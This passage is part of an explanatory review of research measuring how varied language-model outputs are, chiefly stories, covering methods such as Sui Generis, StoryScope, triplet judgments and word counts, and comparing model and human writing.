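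To compare the models with people, eight of the researchers each answered 100 of the prompts. Their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, and the researchers expect a less uniform group of people to differ even more. When they kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, the three models they tried gave answers roughly as varied as the human ones. A low score therefore means that separate users get similar answers to the same request, but one user who keeps asking for a different answer could get more variety.

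These results are only partly about fiction, because the prompts also include requests to roll an imaginary die, name a capital city or recommend a car. The models are also old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

The classifier's accuracy on the 100 test pairs is 79% according to the paper's main text and 71% according to its appendix. Errors matter more as the number of groups grows, because an output counts as new only if the classifier judges it different from every existing group. If the classifier wrongly matched one in five pairs of different stories, independently each time, a story that differed from all five existing groups would have only about a one-in-three chance of counting as new. When the classifier instead fails to match stories with the same plot, it splits that plot into several groups. The order of the outputs can also affect the grouping, since a story may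 resemble two others that don't resemble each other.

### Measuring how predictable the outputs make each other

Khoriaty and colleagues measure diversity without embeddings or a trained classifier. They give a base model the outputs one after another and measure how well it predicts each one. If the stories follow the same pattern, the earlier ones make the later ones easier to predict. The base model only scores the outputs, and it can be different from the model that wrote them.

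The calculation starts with *per-token surprise*, which is −log₂ of the probability that the scoring model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. An output's surprise in bits per byte is the total surprise of its tokens divided by its length in bytes (one byte per ordinary English letter).

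The score has two parts:

- *a*_*k* is the surprise of the output in position *k* when the scoring model has already processed the prompt and the earlier outputs. Khoriaty and colleagues repeat the calculation with the outputs in many random orders and average the results. The last value, *a*_*n*, is the surprise that remains after all the other outputs.
- *C*, or coherence, is 2^(−*h*), where *h* is the average surprise of the outputs when the model processes each of them with only the prompt. At 1 bit per byte, *C* is 0.5. It approaches 0 for gibberish, which no model can predict.

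The diversity score is the product *D* = *C* × *a*_*n*. A high score is supposed to mean that the outputs are plausible and that each is hard to predict from the others.

Khoriaty and colleagues tried the score on artificial sets of ten outputs. With Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, the averages were:

| Set of outputs | First output, *a*₁ | Last output, *a*_*n* | Coherence, *C* | Score, *D* |
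|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text, paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Several kinds of coherent text | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Several kinds of text with scrambled words | 2.36 | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Coherent and incoherent texts mixed | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Random characters | 7.18 | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

The score correctly ranked the paraphrases below the varied texts and was close to zero for random characters. But the scrambled texts scored higher than the coherent ones, and the mixed set scored highest. Multiplying by coherence filters out pure noise but doesn't remove the advantage of partly broken text.

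The result also depends on the scoring model. With GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, the coherent texts scored 0.26 and the scrambled ones 0.19, which is the order the researchers had predicted. Qwen2.5-3B apparently detected the templates underneath the scrambled words. If outputs differ only in ways that the scoring model can't detect, the score underestimates their diversity.

### Results on the OLMo-2 checkpoints

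Khoriaty and colleagues then applied the score to four checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an earlier model in the same series as Olmo 3. They drew ten outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1, using general instructions and prompts from NoveltyBench. Since longer texts give the scoring model more context, they cut all the outputs for a prompt to the same length and dropped prompts where this length was under 50 bytes. That left 150 of the 200 general instructions and 39 of the 100 NoveltyBench prompts.

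| Checkpoint | General instructions | NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The score fell at every stage, and SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total drop on the general instructions and just under two thirds on the NoveltyBench prompts. The change from DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was very small. Scoring the outputs at full length also showed the drops. EAD and SentBERT distances showed the same loss, so the measures of words and of meaning agreed in this experiment.

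It's less clear how much of the drop comes from outputs resembling each other, because the score also depends on how predictable each output is by itself. If seeing some outputs didn't make the others any easier to predict, a set with 1 bit of surprise per byte would score 0.5, while a set of plainer texts with 0.5 bits would score about 0.35. A mixture of sensible and incoherent outputs, like the mixed set in the artificial test, may also have raised the base model's score. But from the second output onwards, surprise was lower for the later checkpoints than for the base model at every position, as one would expect if their outputs shared more patterns.

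The experiment provides little evidence about complete stories, because the researchers stopped every output at 100 tokens, which is an opening paragraph of fiction at most.

Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the product *C* × *a*_*n* because it worked well on the whole of Tevet and Berant's benchmark, so its results there may overstate its accuracy. Even so, it was less accurate than SentBERT on all nine tests of telling high-diversity and low-diversity sets apart. On the difficult story sets, it got 63% right, against SentBERT's 80%. A larger scoring model with 30 billion parameters did slightly worse on most of the tests, though the researchers call that comparison preliminary.

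Comparisons must also use the same number of outputs. With too few, the scoring model has little chance to pick up a shared pattern, and with enough of them even a varied set becomes predictable. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole series of *a*_*k* values, which shows how quickly surprise falls as the model processes more outputs.

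## How can the plots of stories be compared?

Two stories can share no phrases and still have the same events in the same order. Word counts don't detect this, and embedding distances can't separate plot from topic or tone. Measuring plot diversity requires identifying the events in each story and deciding which ones count as the same.

People can compare plots by reading the stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel, for example, asked annotators which of two stories was closer to a third. But reading is slow, so the automatic methods use a language model for at least part of the work.

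### How the Sui Generis score works

In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a man hurrying to the station through an unfamiliar town asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's final reply and had it write 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 continuations and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

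A word count would catch the bakery. It would probably miss the helpful policeman, because the continuations describe his help in many different ways. Xu and colleagues call both kinds of repetition "echoes". Their *Sui Generis* score (Latin for "of its own kind") measures how rarely a model echoes each part of a story when it writes alternatives. They calculate it as follows:

1. Split the story into segments of equal length. They used 50 words for Reddit stories and 30 for plot summaries, which pack more events into each sentence.
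2. Cut the story after the first segment and have a model write 20 continuations from that point. Do the same after the second segment, the third, and so on.
3. Take one segment and all the continuations from earlier cuts. For each continuation, ask GPT-4 whether it contains a similar piece of plot, ignoring details such as names, objects and dates. GPT-4 reasons step by step and then answers yes or no.
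4. For each cut, calculate the share of continuations that got a yes. This is the echo rate, *p*_*i*,*j*, for segment *i* and cut *j*.

The score for segment *i* is a weighted average over all the earlier cuts:

SG_*i* = −Σ λ^*j* ln *p*_*i*,*j* / Σ λ^*j*, with *j* running from 1 to *i* − 1 and λ = 0.9

A high score means the model rarely writes the event. The weights shrink with each later cut, so an echo counts for more when the model was given only the opening.

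Suppose the fourth segment of an invented story tells how a lighthouse keeper rescues a sailor, and some of the model's continuations also include a rescue:

| Cut after segment | Continuations with a rescue | Echo rate | −ln of the rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

The weighted average is 0.81, which is low. If every continuation had included a rescue, the score would be 0.

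An echo rate of zero is a problem because zero has no logarithm. The highest scores Xu and colleagues print are 13.82, or −ln(0.000001), so they apparently replace zero with one in a million. The segment would score 1.40 if only one continuation from the first cut had included a rescue, and 5.39 if none had. A single continuation out of 60 can therefore change the score by about four points, and a story's average depends heavily on how often the model produced no echo at all.

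The number of continuations also matters, because a rare event is more likely to turn up in 100 attempts than in 20. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write one story piece by piece, each time keeping the highest-scoring of 100 options. The story scored as high as human ones when measured with 20 continuations per cut, but with 100 it scored 3.8, 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt.

### Human stories and the model's alternatives

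Xu and colleagues took 50 human stories from WritingPrompts and 50 plot summaries of television episodes from Wikipedia. They had GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-70B write their own versions from the same prompts or opening sentences. Across about 3,700 segments, the human texts scored significantly higher than both models' texts in both collections. Human stories scored more than six points higher than LLaMA-3 stories.

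However, Xu and colleagues don't test human and model stories in quite the same way. They compare a model's story with other continuations by the same model, but they compare a human story with continuations by a model rather than by other people. A high human score therefore shows that people write events the model rarely writes, but not that people write different events from one another. If twenty people had all ended Kafka's story with the policeman turning away, each would have received a high score. Measuring human diversity this way would require many human continuations of the same opening.

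One of their experiments partly addresses this objection. They scored LLaMA-3's stories against GPT-4's continuations, so that the story and the alternatives came from different writers. Scores rose by only 0.6 points on the television plots and 1.6 on WritingPrompts. A mismatch between writers therefore can't explain most of the human advantage, at least when both writers are models.

Some repetition of plot also comes from the prompt, whether a person or a model writes the story. Prompts that led to low-scoring model stories tended to lead to low-scoring human stories too, with a correlation of 0.48 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for LLaMA-3.

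### Does the score follow plot or wording?

To test this, Xu and colleagues had LLaMA-3 paraphrase ten human stories. The Sui Generis score fell by 4% on average, while perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the individual words are, fell by 15%. The stories' ranking by Sui Generis score also changed less than their ranking by perplexity.

The score depends on GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, so the researchers compared these with four people's answers on 20 pairs of plot segments. GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the people's average, compared with 0.50 for an embedding measure and 0.33 for self-BLEU. Asking about the plot directly clearly did better, but the test was small and the people often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

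In another test, four people read nine LLaMA-3 stories, divided into 159 segments, and rated how surprising each segment was given the story so far. The Sui Generis score had a correlation of 0.55 with their average rating, which is higher than the correlation of 0.38 to 0.49 between each reader's ratings and the average of the other three. The result may not hold for human fiction, because a model wrote all nine stories. Surprise is also an indirect check on diversity, since an ending can surprise a reader even if the model writes it every time.

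*Spoiler Alert* (2026) provides further evidence that plot and wording vary separately. Its method generates 100 possible endings for a story, and a judge compares each with the true ending. Across groups of stories, the share of generated endings that didn't match had a correlation of only 0.31 with distinct-2, a measure of lexical diversity. Six model conditions had almost the same lexical diversity but very different shares of endings that didn't match.

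### What short segments leave out

A 50-word segment holds one or two events and may begin or end partway through one. GPT-4 checks for a similar event anywhere in the continuation, so the order of events has little effect on the score. A story that told familiar events in an unusual order, for example by opening with a funeral and working backwards, could get the same low score as one that told them in chronological order.

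Longer stories are also expensive to score. A story with *n* segments needs *n* + 20 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls to a language model. A 500-word story needs 910 calls, which Xu and colleagues priced at about $7 with GPT-4.1. A 5,000-word story would need about 99,000.

*CreativeInstruct* (2026) compares whole stories with each other. A language model treats each story as a graph, with events and characters as points and the relations between them as links. It estimates how many additions, deletions and relabellings would turn one story's graph into another's, scaled so that pairs are comparable. The diversity score is the average over all pairs. This score matched judgments of structural diversity better than measures of meaning did. A separate program that calculates the edits exactly gave comparable results but took far more computation. Because the method needs only the finished stories, researchers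 could apply it to human and model stories in the same way.

### StoryScope turns plots into questions

Another approach is to ask the same questions about every story and compare the answers. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) did this with 61,608 stories averaging 4,753 words. Of these, 10,272 were human stories from anthologies in Books3, a large collection of books. A model inferred a writing prompt from each human story, and five newer models wrote stories from those prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5.

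To produce the questions, GPT-5.1 first filled in a template for each of 600 stories, covering ten aspects of narrative such as characters, events, time and revelations. It then compared the six templates for each prompt, noted where the writers differed, and proposed questions with fixed answers, such as whether the protagonist's own choices resolve the story. The researchers merged near-duplicates, which left 304 questions. Gemini 3 Flash then read every story in full and answered the questions for each one.

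The templates were meant to direct attention away from style. In an early trial, Russell and colleagues ran the process with and without them, and only 6 of the 20 most useful features were the same. Without templates, GPT-5.1 proposed more questions about vocabulary, humour and imagery. For the main tests, the researchers also removed 47 questions that depended on style, which left 257.

The following features separated human stories from those of all five models. The model figures are averages.

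| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the themes | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the story | 46% | 69% |
| The story resolves through inner understanding | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Characters' emotions appear mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Jumps in time, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 2.40 | 2.12 |

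The largest difference in the table is in how stories convey emotion, which has little to do with plot. For example, an AI-written story may describe a fearful character's chest tightening where a human writer might just name the fear. The difference in jumps through time is real but small.

### How well the features identify the writer

Russell and colleagues trained a classifier on the answers and tested it on prompts it hadn't seen. They report macro-F1, which balances missed stories against wrong guesses for each source and averages the results over the sources. Using the 257 features, the classifier scored 93.2% at telling human stories from model stories. Calling everything a model story would score about 45%. It scored 68.4% at naming which of the six sources wrote a story, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In most of its mistakes, it confused one model with another, especially DeepSeek,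 Gemini and Kimi.

Changes in style had little effect on the result. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clichés and overblown passages in 278 of its own stories, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. But "narrative features" covers much more than plot. The score for telling human from model stories was 74.5% with questions about plot alone, 67.8% with questions about events, 62.0% with questions about the order of time, and 55.9% with story length alone.

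### How much narrower the models' stories are

A classifier can separate two groups even if they are equally varied, so Russell and colleagues also measured spread. They turned each story's answers into a point in a many-dimensional space and calculated the average distance between the stories from each source and their centre. This distance was 33.2 for human stories and 27.4 for the models' stories, so the human stories were about a fifth more spread out.

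The centres of two models' stories were 4.3 apart on average, and the centre of the human stories was 6.6 from those of the models. The models' stories are closer to each other than to human stories, but these distances are small compared with the spread among stories from the same source, so many human and model stories make similar choices.

They also measured how rare each story is by its distance from its 25 nearest neighbours. The human story was the rarest of the six for its prompt 57.8% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. But five out of six stories in the pool came from models, so stories resembling those had more potential neighbours. The distance from a source's own centre is less susceptible to this imbalance.

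Each source contributed one story per prompt, so these figures measure diversity across prompts, not among stories written from the same prompt. The design may also favour the human stories. The short prompts included the main characters and setting of each original but little of its distinctive detail, so the models had to invent the rest. Human stories also averaged about 6,400 words, while those by DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi averaged around 3,000, which left less room for subplots and changes of place. Comparing stories of similar length did not change the 93.2% figure, but that check tested whether length affected identification of the writer, not whether it affected the spread of the stories.

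Generating the stories cost about $2,800. Answering the questions cost about $1,600, or less than three cents per story, which makes the method practical for whole collections, unlike Sui Generis.

### Story arcs and narrative functions

Some of StoryScope's questions draw on a simpler approach, which gives each story a single label. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) sorted film synopses into seven story arcs according to how the protagonist's fortunes rise and fall. They compared human synopses from Wikipedia with versions that GPT-4 wrote from the same disguised titles, settings and genres. People with a background in English or story analysis labelled 440 of the synopses. More than half of GPT-4's were "Man in a Hole" stories, in which the protagonist gets into trouble and out again. That was also the most common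 human arc, but people wrote many stories that end badly too. "Riches to Rags", a steady fall, made up 14.6% of human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's, while its opposite, "Rags to Riches", made up 4.4% of human synopses and 13.0% of GPT-4's. Asking GPT-4 for a particular arc helped only partly, since it produced that arc 54% of the time. The results concern a model from 2023, and a set of stories with one arc might still have many plots, since a heist and a divorce can both be Man in a Hole stories. Genre and tone labels, which can also serve as training rewards, have the same limitation.

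*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) labels the parts of each story and compares their order. The method builds on the work of Vladimir Propp, who analysed about a hundred Russian folk tales as sequences of 31 "functions", such as a prohibition, a crime and the hero's departure. Ma and colleagues adapted these into 34 functions for Chinese web fiction, then had three models continue the same text five times each. Two of the continuations by one model, Doubao, followed an identical sequence of seven functions, in which the hero loses his memory and then meets a helper who gives him new powers. The other three were the same except that a fight replaced the memory loss. Qwen's five sequences varied much more. The study had no human continuations for comparison, and the supplied text ended with the hero losing his memory, which narrows what can sensibly come next.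 Human web novels also follow patterns. Ma and colleagues found a typical pattern for each of six kinds of scene in at least 60% of the human samples. Adventure scenes, for example, usually began with a journey and ended with the hero gaining a power or meeting a helper. A fair test of model plots therefore needs to compare them with human stories from the same genre.

### When a language model mislabels the plot

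Ma and colleagues argue that models write repetitive plots because they don't understand narrative functions. In their test, models identified the functions in two short passages with only 9% to 36% accuracy. But Doubao, one of the two best models at this task, wrote the most repetitive continuations, which counts against the explanation. The low scores are better evidence that models can be bad at labeling plots. Ma and colleagues used Qwen for the first round of labels on the human scenes, and people then had to correct the labels.

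Tian and colleagues found similar weaknesses. GPT-3.5 chose the right story arc about 20% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 were right over 35% of the time, but still did worse than people.

Errors at this rate can hide a real difference. Suppose a model labels 40% of story arcs correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other six types. Riches to Rags would then appear to make up 14.4% of the human synopses and 10.4% of GPT-4's, when the true figures were 14.6% and 1.3%. A model that put every unclear plot into the same category would instead make a varied set look uniform. Tian and colleagues avoided both problems in their main comparison by using human labels.

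Newer models that answer narrower questions seem to do better. On 240 answers about 12 stories, StoryScope's annotator scored 0.91 and 0.77 for agreement with two people, where 1 is perfect. The two people scored 0.74 with each other, so at least some of the disagreement comes from questions that have no single right answer. The sample is small, and the test checks only the answers, not the choice of questions. GPT-5.1 chose the questions to find differences between sources, and human readers who wanted to know whether two plots were the same might have asked about other things.

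## Are stories by models more alike than stories by people?

Most direct comparisons find that stories by language models are more alike than stories by people. The Sui Generis and StoryScope results also suggest this. The size of the difference is less certain because it depends on the prompt and on the human stories used for comparison.

### Which of two stories is closer to a third?

It is hard to rate how similar two stories are, but easier to say which of two stories is more like a third, so Thennal D K and Hatzel asked annotators to do the latter. Each annotator reads a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and picks the candidate whose narrative is closer to the reference. The researchers define narrative as the story's theme, course of events and outcome, and tell annotators to ignore style, setting, names and length.

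The human stories are the 200-to-300-word replies to 44 WritingPrompts prompts described earlier. The paper mentions "two pairs" of human stories per prompt, but its totals are consistent only with two stories per prompt. Ten models also wrote two stories for each prompt. Four were frontier models of early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were mid-sized open models, and three were checkpoints of a small Olmo 3 model, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

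People judged 100 of these triplets, with stories from six of the models. One annotator in India and one in Nigeria read each triplet, and they agreed 86% of the time. Three kinds of triplet put a human story up against a model's:

| Reference story by | Candidates by | Triplets | Annotators' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The same model, a person | 7 | The model's story, 100% |
| A model | A different model, a person | 28 | The model's story, 91.1% |
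| A person | Another person, a model | 11 | The model's story, 72.7% |

The first two rows don't prove that the models are less varied. If all the models wrote about the sea and all the people wrote about war, each group's stories would be closest to others from the same group, however varied they were. The third row is more informative, because a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. For example, if the stories were points on a line, with two human stories at 0 and 10 and two model stories at 4 and 6, each model story would be closest to the other one, and each human story would be closer to both model stories than to the other human story. This happens when the models write near the middle of the range and people spread out around it.

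The third row is based on only 11 triplets, though. The model's story won eight of them, and 11 flips of a fair coin would give eight or more heads about one time in nine.

### Using models to compare the stories

To judge many more triplets, Thennal D K and Hatzel tried three automatic annotators and checked them against the people's answers:

- GPT-5 read the three stories and chose the closer candidate. It agreed with the people 81% of the time.
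- GPT-5 described each story's theme, events and outcome, and an embedding model turned the descriptions into numbers. The candidate with the higher cosine similarity to the reference won. This method agreed with the people 82% of the time.
- A small model, trained on GPT-5's choices, scored each candidate against the reference. It agreed 77% of the time.

These figures are close to the 86% agreement between the human annotators. But all three methods depend on GPT-5, so any bias in how it interprets stories could affect all of them. The prompt for the first method also included style and setting as things to consider, while the annotators had to ignore them. The second method is a useful check on this, because its short descriptions leave out most of the style.

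With the second method, the researchers compared 53,240 triplets from all ten models and the human writers. When the reference and one candidate were the two human stories for a prompt, the human candidate won 30.8% of the time. It would have won about half the time if authorship made no difference. The equivalent figure was between 80% and 90% for six of the seven larger models and 73.9% for the seventh, Kimi K2.5. When the reference came from a model, a human candidate won only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time.

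The 30.8% figure depends on which models the human stories are compared with, so it does not measure how alike human stories are. The researchers also used GPT-5 to compare human stories, always drawn from the same collection, with one group of models at a time. Counting only the choices GPT-5 was most confident about, the human candidate won 6.8% of the time against the frontier models, 21.6% against the mid-sized ones and 50.0% against the Olmo 3 checkpoints.

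Thennal D K and Hatzel think the frontier models write a kind of average story, which is fairly close to what any one person might write. The small Olmo 3 models write stories unlike the human ones, so neither candidate has an advantage when the reference is human. A model's figure also depends on which other models it is compared with. The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 had the lowest figure, 62.6%, but it was compared with two later versions of itself.

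Some of the similarity comes from sharing a prompt. When all three stories came from different prompts, the human candidate was closer to the model reference more often, up to 31.9% of the time, but model stories were still usually closer to each other. Length may matter too, since a 250-word story has room for only one or two turns of plot. In StoryScope, which used much longer stories, the human stories were also more spread out than the model stories, but only by about a fifth.

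### Asking for something different

Thennal D K and Hatzel tested whether models write less similar stories when asked to. The models in a group took turns writing, and each was given all the group's earlier stories and told to make the next one as different as possible. A model's stories became less similar to its own earlier ones, but they were still much closer to other models' stories than to human ones.

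Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 also had little effect on how often the two later Olmo 3 checkpoints matched their own stories, as measured with the small trained annotator. The SFT checkpoint's rate, however, fell from 99.2% to 76.9%. Changing top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three checkpoints.

The annotators' choices show which of two candidates was closer, but not how close either one was. The results therefore don't show that the stories stayed equally alike. If every model story moved twice as far from the others but was still closer to them than to the human stories, the annotators would make the same choices. This may be why the results look worse than those from NoveltyBench, where models that had their earlier answers in context gave roughly as many different answers as people. NoveltyBench counts the different answers directly and covers much more than fiction.

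### Eleven words in most of the stories

Hamilton and Mimno measured repetition more simply, by counting words. They wrote five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", and sent each version 1,000 times to each of four small models. This produced 20,000 stories for about $180.

Another model then picked out the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. The researchers selected eleven especially common words that at least two of the four models used: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and one setting, lighthouse. At least one of the eleven appears in 88.3% of the stories, and adding 50 more words to the list raises that share to 98%. "Lighthouse" alone appears in 51.2% of the stories and "keeper" in 48.1%.

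Hamilton and Mimno's counts show large differences between the models in the names, although they write that the models differ little. The table gives uses per million words, with published novels for comparison.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 7B Thinking | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
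| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

Three of the models each use a different character name most often, and Claude Haiku rarely uses any of the three. Lighthouses appear in stories by all four models, and more than half of Claude Haiku's stories have the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". A user who switched models would probably find a different character name but a similar setting.

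In WritingPrompts, by contrast, only 235 of 272,600 human stories mention a lighthouse, and only 50 contain the name Elias. The comparison is not quite fair, because the people on the forum were answering thousands of different premises, few of which called for a lighthouse, while the models had no premise. Nobody asked thousands of people to "write a story" and counted which details recurred. The researchers also chose the eleven words because they were common in the models' stories. A fairer test would also take the eleven most common names, places and jobs from human stories and count how many of those stories contain any of them.

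The bare requests don't show how often the lighthouse appears when a user supplies a premise, leaving the model fewer details to invent. Hamilton and Mimno say that more complex prompts and larger models produced similar behaviour, but they give no figures for either. The triplet study partly fills this gap, because it used real premises and frontier models and still found that the narratives were alike. It didn't count words, so it can't show whether the same names and places recur.

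### Looking for the lighthouse in the training data

Because the training data for Olmo 3 is public, Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the eleven words. In the data for the base model, the words are about as rare as in published novels. They are more common in the stories used for post-training:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with one of the eleven words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
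| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

These shares are still far too low for simple imitation to explain the results. "Elara" occurs 108 times per million words in the post-training stories and about 60 times as often in Olmo's stories. "Lighthouse" occurs more than 190 times as often in Olmo's stories.

Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but didn't test, that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Much of the fiction in the data is fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media, and some of it is sexually explicit or crude. A model that learned to avoid all that might converge on the harmless stories that remain.

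Another possibility is that the few training stories that answer a request with no details contain far more lighthouses than the rest. Most requests in the data may ask for something specific, and an average over all the stories would then hide the rate in the ones that matter most. The researchers didn't separate the stories by type of request.

The higher share in the DPO data doesn't show that DPO taught the model to write about lighthouses either. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, training on those pairs wouldn't particularly push the model towards writing about them. The software that identified fiction also made mistakes. In a test with equal numbers of fiction and non-fiction texts, a quarter of the texts it labelled as fiction were non-fiction.

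### Sixty models and sixty people

A set of human stories usually has many more authors than a set of model stories. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) avoided this by using 60 models and 60 people. Each was asked to write one story for each of four sets of three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The stories were to include all three words, have no more than five sentences and avoid an obvious storyline. Removing those that were much too short or too long left 431 stories.

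The study used embeddings to measure how far each story was from the others written for the same three words. For all four sets of words, human stories were further from the others than the models' stories were. A separate analysis by theme also found more themes among the human stories. When the three words were unrelated, such as "gloom", "payment" and "exist", people's stories became more varied, while the variety of the models' stories didn't change significantly.

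The models also shared stock phrases. "In the heart of the" occurred 33 times in their stories and "once upon a time in" occurred 11 times, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human stories. So even if every user chose a different model, their stories would probably vary less than stories by the same number of people writing without one. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.7, which may have made their stories somewhat more alike.

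Ismayilzada and colleagues also report that people's stories had higher lexical diversity than the models' stories. This is weak evidence of how much the stories resemble each other, because lexical diversity was measured within each story, as the share of its phrases that don't repeat. The models also wrote longer stories, and longer texts tend to score lower on this measure.

To test who would notice the difference, the study also had two expert raters (psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing), 96 members of the public and three language models rate stories for creativity on a five-point scale.

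| Raters | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Members of the public | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more from the others, while the public and the language models gave them lower ratings. The analysis combined human and model stories, and the model stories were longer, more elaborately written and more alike. So the language models might favor conventional stories, or they and the public might simply favor longer, more elaborate prose.

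### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared models with one another on a larger scale. It took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and sampled 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The requests include mottos, product descriptions and other short tasks as well as creative writing.

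The researchers averaged the cosine similarity between a model's answers to each request. In 79% of cases the average was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers overlapped word for word. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

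Interpreting these figures requires knowing how similar two answers would be if they shared only the request. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to different requests, but say this only illustrates the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a better comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief.

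An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what we would expect if their answers had different ideas. But in the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% or 32% scored that high, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified different ideas. Some convergence remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

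The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible groups of answers, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from 43 open models, which the original team had shared with them. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%, so the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than the original description suggests.

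Neither study compared these answers with human ones. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and most might do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online survey, but they didn't use the responses as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### When people write with a model's ideas

Many people use models for ideas and then write the text themselves. In an early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Each writer was randomly assigned no help, the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five such ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

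Having the option of five ideas raised stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%. The usefulness rating included how publishable a story seemed. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored lower on a creativity test beforehand, while those who had scored highest gained little.

The researchers then measured how close each story's embedding was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with unaided stories, similarity was 0.87 points higher when writers had one idea available and 0.72 points higher when they had five. Each increase is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories. Having more ideas available didn't clearly restore the lost variety, though writers requested only 2.55 of the five on average.

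The stories in both AI groups were also about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were. Doshi and Hauser conclude that the ideas anchored writers to a starting point. A later review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, warns that the wider evidence on AI and creativity doesn't establish a single anchoring mechanism. The experiment does show a conflict between individual and collective interests, because the tool improved individual stories on average but made the stories more alike as a group.

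### Comparing a model with the human baseline

Repeating such an experiment for every new model would be slow and expensive. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) propose a cheaper warning sign that needs only the model's stories and unaided human stories for the same prompt. They call similarity among these stories "crowding".

For each pair of stories, they convert the cosine similarity to a score between 0 and 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 2. The average score is κ_H for pairs of human stories and κ_A for pairs by one model. Two numbers compare them:

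Δ = κ_A − κ_H, or 0 if the result is negative

ρ = (1 − κ_A)/(1 − κ_H)

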